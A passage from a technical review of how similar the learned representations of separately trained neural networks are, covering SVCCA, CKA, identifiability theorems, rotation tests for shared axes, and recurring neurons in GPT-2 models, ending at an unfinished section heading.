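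In their clearest example of agreement between seeds, they trained two small networks to compute four functions of a single number and compared the last hidden layers. The most active units of the two networks looked quite different when plotted over the inputs, but the leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. At least four nearly shared directions had to exist, though, because both networks produced roughly the same four outputs as weighted sums of that layer.

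In a more informative test on CIFAR-10, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different starting weights, found the leading SVCCA directions for corresponding layers, and restricted a layer's activations to those directions without retraining. In a layer with 512 units, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching this with randomly chosen units, or with the most active ones, took many more dimensions. The directions were also spread over many units, since keeping 100 units could not preserve the accuracy that 20 directions gave.

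So the directions on which the two networks agree contain most of what the classifier needs. It is less clear that they are useful *because* the networks agree on them. The experiment compared them with single units, not with the directions of greatest variance in one network, which might have done equally well and can be found without a second network.

These results concern only the best-aligned directions, not the average over all directions. In the layer-matching test described earlier, Kornblith and colleagues found the corresponding layer only 9.9% of the time with the SVCCA average and 15.1% with a version that squares the correlations, far less often than with linear CKA. Changing the share of variance that SVCCA keeps did not help. Kornblith and colleagues also cite Raghu and colleagues' paper and Wang and colleagues' paper as earlier work suggesting little similarity between intermediate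 layers. SVCCA averaged over all directions therefore disagrees with subspace match less than the toy example suggests.

CKA is the score that most clearly supports similarity across seeds. Kornblith and colleagues found that it approached 1 as they widened the layers, and that early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than late ones. To find which directions were responsible, they took each direction of variation in one network and measured how much the other network's table of inner products stretched and turned it. The two networks' tables had similar effects on the directions of greatest variance, but there were far fewer of these directions than units. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

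### Why the scores disagree

A constructed example shows how two layers can have a CKA near 1 and an empty maximum match. Suppose each network's layer has 100 units, each with variance 1. Ten uncorrelated signals, shared by both networks and spread evenly over the layer, supply 70% of each unit's variance, and noise unique to that unit supplies the other 30%. With many inputs, the scores are as follows.

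| Noise in each unit | Relative error when the other layer predicts a unit | Subspace match, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | CCA (average) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Network B can reconstruct the ten signals almost perfectly by averaging over its units, but it has no information about network A's noise. At 20% noise, every unit of A is within the tolerance, but at 30% they all miss it and the first pass of the pruning deletes them. This small change in noise moves the score from one end of its range to the other. CKA drops by only 0.04, because the ten shared directions have by far the most variance. Average CCA is low in both rows because it gives the 90 noise directions as much weight as any others. SVCCA would give about the same figure, because the directions it keeps to explain 99% of the variance include nearly all of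 the noise.

Real layers needn't look like this, but Kornblith and colleagues did observe many shared large directions combined with unshared small ones. That combination would produce both their high CKA and Wang and colleagues' near-zero match.

A second reason for the disagreement is that subspace match, despite its name, depends on the axes. Suppose network A's two units are *u* and *w*, and network B's are *u* and *v*, where all three variables are uncorrelated with equal variance. The two copies of *u* match, so the score is 0.5. Now rotate A's layer by 45 degrees, so that its units become $(u+w)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-w)/\sqrt{2}$. The subspace is unchanged, and average CCA remains 0.5. But each unit of A now has a relative error of 0.71, so no units match at any tolerance below that.

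If the two layers span exactly the same subspace, the rotation makes no difference, because every unit passes whichever axes are used. If their subspaces only partly overlap, the score depends on whether individual units lie in the shared part. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that most units in the middle layers can't be accurately predicted from the other network, but weaker evidence that the two layers share little of their subspaces.

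### Isomorphic subspaces and wide layers

Wang and colleagues left open whether networks learn different representations or subspace match is a poor measure of similarity. Johnson (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. Johnson first argued that two networks can have identical outputs and no match in a hidden layer.

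Such a case is easy to construct. Let network A have two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and output their sum. Let network B have the hidden units max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, −*x* − 1), and output their sum plus 1. For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, both networks give 2, 1, 1 and 2. No hidden unit of either network lies in the span of the other network's hidden units, so the maximum match with zero tolerance is empty, but the average CCA for the two layers is 0.95.

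That part of the objection is sound, but it shows only that equal outputs don't imply a match. A low match can still be informative, because the hidden layers in such a case do differ. The second part is weaker. Johnson points out that the two hidden layers may still span isomorphic subspaces, and suggests that we should therefore regard them as identical. But any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension are isomorphic. By this standard, any layer with 64 independent units is identical to any other such layer, including one from a network trained on a different task.

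Ignoring every linear map is less extreme, but it runs into Kornblith and colleagues' limit on layers with too few inputs. To see why, suppose two layers each have *p* units and *n* inputs, with $p \ge n$, and both activation matrices *X* and *Y* have rank *n*. We can add $p - n$ rows to each matrix to get invertible square matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then $A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$ is invertible and $\tilde X A = \tilde Y$. The first *n* rows of this equation are $XA = Y$, so for any third layer *Z* and any score *s* that is unchanged by linear maps,

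$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) .$$

The score would be the same even if layer *X* came from a trained network and *Y* were random noise. Subspace match has the same problem, since all the units match when there are too few inputs. Having too few inputs would have raised Wang and colleagues' scores, so it can't explain why they were near zero.

In convolutional layers, the limit depends on what counts as a unit. When Raghu and colleagues compare the same layer in two networks, they follow Li and colleagues in treating each channel as a unit and each image position as a separate measurement, which gives few columns and many rows. Positions in different layers do not correspond, so for those comparisons Raghu and colleagues treat every position of every channel as its own unit. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid then has 65,536 units, more than the number of images in CIFAR-10.

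### When equal outputs imply a shared subspace

Wang and colleagues explained the similarity near the output by saying that accurate networks must agree there. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. It applies to models that assign probabilities to a set of outputs in the following way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

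Here *f*(*x*) is the last layer's representation of input *x*, a vector of *M* numbers, and *g*(*y*) is a vector of weights for output *y*. Ordinary classifiers have this form, with classes as outputs. So do language models such as GPT-2, where *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

The proof needs only a few lines. Choose a reference output $y_0$ and subtract its log-probability from that of another output. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels:

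$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) .$$

Now choose *M* other outputs $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and make the differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ the columns of an $M \times M$ matrix *L*. The *M* log-probability differences for input *x* are then the entries of $L^\top f(x)$. Suppose a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, assigns the same probabilities to all outputs for all inputs. Its log-probability differences are the same too, so

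$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x) = A f(x) .$$

The matrix *A* is invertible and doesn't depend on *x*. The two last layers are therefore the same up to a linear map, so they span the same subspace.

The argument can fail at the step that inverts the matrices. Roeder and colleagues assume that one can choose outputs that make both *L* and *L*′ invertible, and call this the diversity condition. It requires at least *M* + 1 outputs, whose weight vectors must also differ in enough directions. Language models have plenty of outputs. For example, the smallest GPT-2 has *M* = 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

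Image classifiers often have too few classes for identical outputs to force agreement across the whole last layer. Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 64 units in its last layer and only ten classes. Ten outputs give nine independent differences, so two such networks with identical outputs must agree on nine weighted sums of their units, while the other 55 dimensions may differ. Kornblith and colleagues measured a shared subspace of about ten dimensions, which is close to this minimum, although their networks' outputs were only similar. The two small networks in the previous part also fit the pattern. If we read their output as the log-odds between two classes, each network has one output difference and two hidden units. One canonical correlation therefore has to be 1, and it is. The outputs don't determine the other, which is 0.89.

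Even when the diversity condition holds, the theorem does not fix the axes of the representation. As in the earlier argument for ignoring linear maps, the weights *g* can undo any invertible linear map of *f* and leave every probability unchanged. Two models with identical outputs may have last layers that differ by a stretch or shear, with different distances between inputs and no matching units. This fits what Wang and colleagues found near the output, where the maximum match was large but there were hardly any small simple matches. If the linear map between two layers mixes all the units, a small group in one layer need not have a counterpart in the other.

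The theorem also covers only the last layer. The proof works because the log-probabilities are linear in *f*(*x*), and they are not linear in the activations of earlier layers. As of 2025, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues still described extending the theorem to intermediate layers as an open problem.

Real networks are trained imperfectly on finite data, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close they come to the ideal. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional last layer, average CCA between two networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 to recognise which lower patch of an image belongs with a given upper patch. Linear similarity between two runs increased during training, and was higher with more training data and with wider hidden layers (from 64 to 8,192 units).

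They also compared four published GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more strongly correlated under SVCCA than three earlier layers were. This is loosely consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models have different values of *M*, and two models with different *M* cannot have identical outputs unless the larger one leaves some dimensions unused.

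### Nearly equal outputs

No two training runs end with exactly the same output probabilities, so it matters whether *nearly* equal probabilities imply nearly equal representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that they don't if the difference in probabilities is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure. The KL divergence is the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*′(*y* | *x*) over inputs and over outputs drawn from the first model, *p*.

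Their counterexample is easiest to picture with *M* = 2. In the first model, the classes' weight vectors *g*(*y*) lie on a circle of radius $\rho$ around the origin, and each input's *f*(*x*) points closer to the vector of its own class than to any other. In the second model, the classes' positions on the circle are shuffled, and each cluster of inputs moves with its class. A class that sat between cats and dogs may now sit between ships and trucks, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map can undo the change. As $\rho$ increases, the representations *f*(*x*) stay the same, but both models become almost certain of the same class for every input, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero.

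Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and got these values:

| Length of the weight vectors, $\rho$ | KL divergence | CCA (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is consistent with the identifiability theorem, because the theorem's proof uses the log-probabilities of all outputs, however unlikely, while KL divergence weights each output by its probability. If one model gives an output a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the other gives it $10^{-12}$, their log-probabilities differ by 13.8, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. Two models can therefore agree on every plausible answer and still disagree widely about the relative chances of the implausible ones, which contain much of the information about *f*. Nielsen and colleagues note that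 language models are often in this situation, since only a few next tokens are plausible in most contexts.

It also follows that two classifiers trained on data with one label per input can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

They looked for the same effect in trained networks. Two ResNet18 classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average CCA of only 0.55. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. This resembles the construction, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than in the first row of the table. The networks therefore perform almost equally well with different representations, but their output distributions are not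 nearly equal. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes the order of the clusters matter more than it would in an ordinary classifier.

To recover a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a distance that gives unlikely outputs full weight. Its main term is

$$\max_{y}\; \mathrm{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right], \qquad \psi(y) = \mathrm{sd}_x\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)\big],$$

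where $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation over inputs and $\psi'$ is the same quantity as $\psi$ for the second model. Further terms treat the reference output in the same way, swap the roles of inputs and outputs, and compare the scales $\psi$ and $\psi'$. In the simulated pair above, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude.

If the distance between two models is at most $\delta$, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\delta$. The dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the covariances between paired directions in the two layers. The theorem requires a somewhat stronger form of the diversity condition, which must hold for the chosen inputs as well as the outputs. It also excludes models that give two outputs equal probability for every input.

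The guarantee is limited because the theorem's assumption and conclusion both concern log-probabilities. The theorem compares $L^\top f(x)$ with $L'^\top f'(x)$, and the entries of these vectors are log-probability differences. This is a legitimate way to compare last layers when linear maps don't matter, since $L^\top f$ is an invertible linear map of *f*. The bound is also loose. It is informative only when $\delta$ is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for a two-dimensional layer and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply, even with two dimensions.

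Networks with closer output distributions still tended to have more similar representations outside the range of the bound. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks from 20 seeds on an artificial classification task, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. The wider networks had closer output distributions by the new measure and more similar representations, with less variation between pairs. Roeder and colleagues, using CCA, and Kornblith and colleagues, using CKA, had already found that wider networks have more similar representations.

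## Rotating a layer to test whether networks share axes

Two layers can span the same subspace even if their units divide it along different axes. The identifiability theorem doesn't determine the axes, and rotation-invariant scores such as CCA and CKA can't detect a difference in them. To test for shared axes, a researcher can multiply the activation matrix *X* of a layer in one trained network by a random rotation *Q*, then compare the unit-matching score between *XQ* and the other network's activation matrix *Y* with the score between *X* and *Y*.

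The rotation preserves the subspace and all distances between inputs, so any change in the score comes from the axes. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, a random rotation would leave the score the same on average. For example, if two copies of the square from the worked example have the same orientation, their matched units correlate at 1, and randomly rotating one copy lowers the average correlation to 0.90. If the second copy already has a random orientation, the average is 0.90 both before and after the rotation.

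The score can fall much further in wide layers. If two identical layers each have 512 uncorrelated units of equal variance, randomly rotating one of them lowers a unit's best correlation from 1 to about 0.13.

### Soft matching and gradual rotation

Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams ran this test in *Soft Matching Distance*. They compared two hypotheses about networks trained from different starting weights. The convergent basis hypothesis is that the networks learn similar units, while the arbitrary basis hypothesis is that they learn similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes.

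They also wanted to compare different architectures, whose layers often differ in width, and one-to-one matching can't do that. Their score treats matching as an optimal transport problem, which is the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. Each of network A's *p* units holds a share 1/*p* of the goods, each of network B's *q* units needs a share 1/*q*, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from unit *i* to unit *j*. With $r_{ij}$ as the correlation between the two units, the score is

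$$s(X, Y) = \max_{P \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{q} .$$

A unit may split its goods among several partners, though this has no advantage when the layers have the same width.

Soft matching limits how much weight each unit can receive, which matters when one layer is much wider than the other. Suppose network A has three units, network B has three others that are uncorrelated with A's, and network C has copies of all six. Many-to-one matching scores C as a perfect match for both A and B, although A and B have nothing in common. Under soft matching, each unit of A holds a third of the total weight, but its copy in C can receive only a sixth. Half of A's weight must therefore go to unrelated units, so A and C score 0.5.

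Khosla and Williams rotated the layer gradually, rather than comparing only the original axes with one random set. They drew a random rotation *Q* and computed its fractional powers, $Q^\alpha = \exp(\alpha \log Q)$, for $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). In two dimensions, if *Q* turns the layer by 60 degrees, $Q^{1/2}$ turns it by 30. If the two networks share axes, the score should fall steadily as $\alpha$ grows.

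The fall appeared in every comparison they describe. They found it in both an early and a late convolutional layer of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They also found it between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They conclude that the axes align more than expected by chance, though the axes are clearly not identical.

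A drop in the matching score under rotation rules out unrelated axes, but it doesn't always mean that particular units have counterparts. Suppose every unit in both networks is the sum of one shared signal, such as the contrast of the image, and independent noise with the same variance as the signal. Every unit of A then correlates at 0.5 with every unit of B, so the matching score is 0.5 however we pair them. After a random rotation, the signal has a positive weight in about half of A's new units and a negative weight in the rest, so the average correlation falls to about zero. No unit of A has a partner of its own in B, even though such a large drop looks like strong evidence for shared axes. Pairing the original units at random would reveal this, because a random pairing would score as high as the best one.

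### Axes that matter to one network

Brown and colleagues distinguish privileged axes from convergent ones. A network's axes are privileged if its performance depends on them, and convergent if a separately trained network learns the same ones. A network could have privileged axes that no other network shares, if many different sets of axes work equally well.

In a purely linear network, no axes are privileged, because the next layer can undo any rotation. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit's weighted sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a rotation before this step changes what gets set to zero.

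Suppose a layer computes the weighted sums *u* and *v* and then applies ReLU. One input gives (−2, 1) and another gives (−2, −1). ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can distinguish them. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees before ReLU changes the sums to $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. Both sums are negative for both inputs, so ReLU turns both inputs into (0, 0), and retraining the later layers cannot separate them.

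To measure how much this matters in practice, Brown and colleagues took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 with 92% accuracy. They then

1. multiplied the weighted sums of the first layer by a random rotation,
2. froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same images,
3. did the same to the second layer, with the first two now frozen, and continued through the network.

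Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose substantially, about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so for deeper layers.

The axes of this network are therefore privileged. Khosla and Williams's test can't show whether a network depends on its axes, because they rotated recorded activations and left the network itself unchanged. Brown and colleagues' test does show this, but not whether a second network would learn the same axes, because a random rotation will almost always produce bad axes even if there are thousands of good sets.

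### Axes that two networks share

For the second question, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different seeds and reordered the units of one to maximise the sum of the covariances between paired units. They call the score permutation correlation and average it over all layers. With ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, this average stayed nearly constant and well below 1 as they widened the network up to 32-fold.

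This result weakened another argument that networks share the same units. Earlier researchers had reordered the units of one wide CIFAR-10 network to match another's, averaged the two sets of weights, and found that the averaged network made hardly more errors than the originals. One explanation is that wide networks are nearly the same apart from the numbering of their units. But in wider networks, the units did not match any better, even though averaging worked better. Averaging also improved with width when Brown and colleagues skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. They concluded that wide networks tolerate noise well, and that the second network acts partly as noise.

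Untrained pairs scored higher than trained ones at all but the narrowest widths, and Brown and colleagues took this as evidence against convergent axes.

The conclusion seems to contradict Khosla and Williams's, but the two groups used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained pair with the same pair after a rotation, so they were testing whether the axes align better than random axes would. Brown and colleagues' comparison tests whether training makes units match better than they did at the start. Suppose two trained networks score 0.5, or 0.4 after a rotation, and two untrained networks score 0.6. Both groups' findings are then correct. (These figures are invented, since both groups give their results as curves.)

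Two untrained networks can have a high score without sharing any axes. Suppose a layer's starting weights *W* are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as is common. Then for any rotation *Q*, the rotated weights *WQ* have the same distribution as *W*, so rotating the layer can't change the average score if we measure it before the nonlinear step. The match between untrained units must therefore come from something other than shared axes.

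At least two factors could explain why units in different random networks correlate. Photographs vary mostly in a few respects, such as brightness, so random weighted sums of their pixels tend to correlate. Width also contributes, because two very wide random layers sample the same distribution of possible units so densely that nearly every unit in one has a close partner in the other. Brown and colleagues note that the random differences between starting networks disappear as the width goes to infinity.

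The comparison therefore shows that training doesn't raise the overall level of matching in these networks, but it isn't good evidence that the axes are unrelated. To measure how much training aligns the axes, one would subtract the rotated score from the original score for each pair, trained and untrained, and compare the two differences. By the argument above, the untrained pair's difference should be close to zero, so even a modest fall under rotation in trained networks suggests that training aligned some axes.

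In the networks that Kapoor and colleagues tested, scores rose with training, mainly in deeper layers, so the baselines don't fully explain the scores. Averaging over all layers could hide such a rise, but the architectures and datasets also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Brown and colleagues also made axes converge more. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. So the axes of later layers depend partly on those of earlier ones, and some of the difference between seeds may start in the first few layers.

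### Permutation, rotation and linear scores on the same networks

Kapoor and colleagues applied the rotation test to larger networks, alongside the three scores mentioned earlier. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, changing only the seed within each pair. They used each channel's response at the centre of the image, and later checked that a randomly chosen position gave much the same results. To compute each score, they found the best permutation, rotation or linear map from one network's activations to the other's, then measured the correlation between the mapped activations and the other network's activations on held-out images.

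All three scores were highest in the first layers and fell with depth. Kapoor and colleagues describe the deeper layers as still aligned, with scores above 0.5. They must mean the rotation and linear scores, which they plot but do not tabulate, because the lowest permutation scores were between 0.20 and 0.29. The table gives the ranges over the layers of each ImageNet network.

| Network | Permutation score, original axes | Permutation score, one network rotated | Excess of original over rotated |
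|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues evidently calculated these percentages by dividing the difference between the original and rotated scores by the rotated score, because a positive score can't drop by 202%, as they report for one layer of ResNet18. The original score in that layer was therefore about three times the rotated one. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the original score exceeded the rotated one by at most 64%, and rotation slightly raised the score in at least one layer of ResNet50. Rotation also lowered the average score by about 15% for a pair of ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels.

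These results support Khosla and Williams's conclusion that convolutional networks share axes to some extent, but not Kapoor and colleagues' stronger claim that the permutation scores alone indicate "a strong one-to-one correspondence" between neurons. In ResNet18 the best-matched layer scored 0.72, but some layer still scored 0.58 after a random rotation had removed any correspondence between units. The highest rotated scores in the table, from 0.56 to 0.74, are far above the scores expected from uncorrelated units, about 0.13 with 512 units and 0.3 with 64. This suggests that the layers with those high scores vary mostly along a few directions, so that nearly any unit can be matched with one that correlates with it. The lowest rotated scores, from 0.14 to 0.18, are only slightly above 0.13.

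In the lowest-scoring layers, the correspondence is weak in absolute terms. Correlations there are typically 0.2 to 0.3, so a unit predicts at most 4% to 9% of its partner's variance. These correlations are also well below the 0.5 at which Li and colleagues counted a unit as matched.

Kapoor and colleagues take the small gap between the rotation and linear scores to mean that the networks share their geometry and not just their subspaces. That's a reasonable inference, but overfitting may have shrunk the gap. A linear map has many more free weights than a rotation and can fit accidents of the training images, which lowers its score on held-out images.

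They also tracked the rotation score through training and found that nearly all of the increase came in the first pass through the data, long before accuracy stopped improving. They attribute this to the shared images and architecture rather than the final solution to the task. But one pass through ImageNet covers over a million labelled photographs, so the networks had already learned a lot by then. The rotation score also measures geometry, so it can't show when the axes became aligned.

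### Why convolutional networks might share axes

Khosla and Williams suggested that ReLU makes some axes special because it acts on each unit separately, and Kapoor and colleagues built a short argument on this. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so if a rotation *Q* maps one network's activations onto another's, the result can't be negative either. They infer that *Q* has no negative entries. Any such rotation is a permutation, because any two of its columns are at right angles, which means the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Since no entry is negative, each product must be zero, so no two columns have a nonzero entry in the same row. There are as many rows as columns, and each column has length 1, so each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1.

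The inference about *Q* is the weak step. It holds if the activations include vectors along every axis, where one unit is active and all the others are zero. If the activations stay in a narrower region, some rotations keep all their coordinates positive. For example, if a layer has two units and every activation vector lies between 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis, rotating the layer by 20 degrees moves the vectors to between 50 and 80 degrees, where both units are still positive. The argument also assumes that the two layers have exactly the same geometry, which isn't true of real networks.

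When Kapoor and colleagues trained several vision transformers from different seeds, however, the permutation scores were statistically indistinguishable before and after rotation in every layer. The rotation and linear scores were again close, so the transformers seem to share geometry but not axes. Kapoor and colleagues' explanation is that transformers use GeLU, which is smoother than ReLU, and often have no nonlinear step in the layer before the output.

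Where they measured probably matters more than the choice of function. They used the vector for the class token, an extra input position that collects information about the whole image. Each transformer block adds its output to this vector, and no nonlinear function acts on the vector's entries one by one between blocks. GeLU acts on single units, but only on the hidden units inside each block. The result is therefore good evidence that the class-token vector has no shared axes, but not that transformers have none anywhere. Researchers have applied a rotated baseline to the hidden units of GPT-2, a language model, and found that a small share of these units recur.

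*Contravariance Theory* cites the above-chance scores from both groups as consistent with its claim that weak and strong alignment become equivalent in the limit. They are, but above-chance scores are only weak evidence of equivalence. The transformer result fits the claim less well, because the networks' representations matched closely up to a rotation but their axes did not match at all.

### Axes that come from the analysis

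Many researchers who look for dimensions shared by vision networks don't use the units. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored the universality of hundreds of thousands of principal components from networks with different architectures and training tasks. Principal components are the uncorrelated directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The score measures how well linear regression can predict a component from other networks' activations, on images not used to fit the regression.

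Rotating a layer changes its units but not its principal components, so this score can't detect shared units. It measures something closer to subspace match, applied to principal components instead of units. If a component has a high score, other networks contain the same information in some weighted sum of their units, but they may not have a single unit or principal component that resembles it.

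In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They assumed that neurons have no canonical correspondence across models, so they avoided comparing individual neurons. They did not test this assumption, but it is sensible for a collection with so many transformers.

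They showed every model 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the layer before the output. For each model they computed a table *S* of similarities between all pairs of images, based on the distances between their activation vectors. They then approximated the table with 50 dimensions:

$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W_{ik} \ge 0 .$$

$W_{ik}$ is the weight of image *i* on dimension *k*. Without the condition on the right, the dimensions would be arbitrary, because *WQ* fits equally well for any rotation *Q*: $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WW^\top$. Forbidding negative weights rules out most rotations, for the same reason that ReLU does in Kapoor and colleagues' argument, but here the condition comes from the analysis, not the network. Two networks with the same geometry, like the square and its turned copy, have the same *S* and therefore the same possible dimensions,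 even if none of their units match.

Mahner and colleagues scored each dimension by matching each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and averaging the squared cosine between partners. The dimensions have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. The researchers corrected for this with a null baseline made by shuffling one model's images. The corrected scores ran from 0.0003, which is about chance, to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a median agreement of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached only 64% of what was attainable. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the range.

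People who looked at the images with the highest weights found the universal dimensions much easier to interpret. They could see no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped images by the kind of object they showed. But Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's universality and how much it contributed to reconstructing its model's similarity table. The dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to its geometry as the shared ones.

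## Neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models

The rotation tests on vision models give one score per layer, so they can't show which units two networks share. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on one neuron at a time. They compared five GPT-2 small models (about 160 million weights and 36,864 neurons each) and five GPT-2 medium models (about 410 million weights and 98,304 neurons each). Models of the same size differ only in their random seed. The neurons are the hidden units inside each transformer block, where GeLU acts on each unit separately.

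A new seed is about the smallest change one can make to a training run, so Gurnee and colleagues expected the share of recurring neurons to be a rough upper bound for models that also differ in data or architecture.

### Four notions of universality

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that researchers can mean by calling a neural mechanism universal:

- Functional universality means that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
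- Algorithmic universality means that they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two networks that sort lists may use different sorting methods.
- Representational universality means that their representations contain similar information. For example, both may keep track of a word's position in the text, in whatever form.
- Implementation universality means that individual components, such as single neurons, do the same specialised job in both.

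Implementation universality means agreement between individual neurons, while representational universality means agreement between subspaces or geometries. The other two kinds concern what a network does, which similarity scores for activations don't measure directly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured functional universality on its own, using the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. The models converged early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did.

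### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues took model *a* as the reference and correlated each of its neurons with every neuron in models *b* to *e*, regardless of layer. They computed the correlations over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

Picking the best of 98,304 candidates raises the correlation, and so does any shared geometry. To correct for both, they repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activation matrix in the other model by a random matrix *R*, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each column of the result is a random blend of all the neurons in that layer. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the four other models:

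$$e_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \Big( \max_j\, r_{ij}^{(m)} \;-\; \max_j\, \bar r_{ij}^{(m)} \Big) .$$

Here $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron *i* of model *a* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and $\bar r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between the same neuron *i* and blend *j*. Both searches have the same number of candidates, so the advantage of picking the best of many largely cancels out, leaving the part of the match that depends on the neuron axes.

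*R* is not exactly a rotation, because it also stretches the layer, but this hardly matters here. Each column of *R* points in a uniformly random direction, just like a column of a random rotation, and correlation ignores the column's length. The only remaining difference is that the columns of *R* are nearly, rather than exactly, at right angles to each other.

Some constructed cases show what the score measures. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, as in GPT-2 medium, with equal variance and no correlations except where noted in the table. For simplicity, the search covers only one layer of the other model.

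| The other model's layer | Best correlation | Baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| A copy with randomly rotated axes | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Every neuron in both layers is half one shared signal, half its own noise | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| An exact copy, where the neuron is one of 100 identical ones | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third case is the shared-signal example, for which the rotation test on whole layers could give a misleading result. Excess correlation handles it correctly. Some random blends add up the shared signal across thousands of neurons and average out the noise, so the best blend matches better than any single neuron.

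In the fourth case the score is too strict. The neuron has perfect counterparts, but its signal makes up so much of the layer's variance that random blends pick it up too, so its score only just reaches 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among their universal neurons, so their count may leave out some neurons that do recur.

### How many neurons recur

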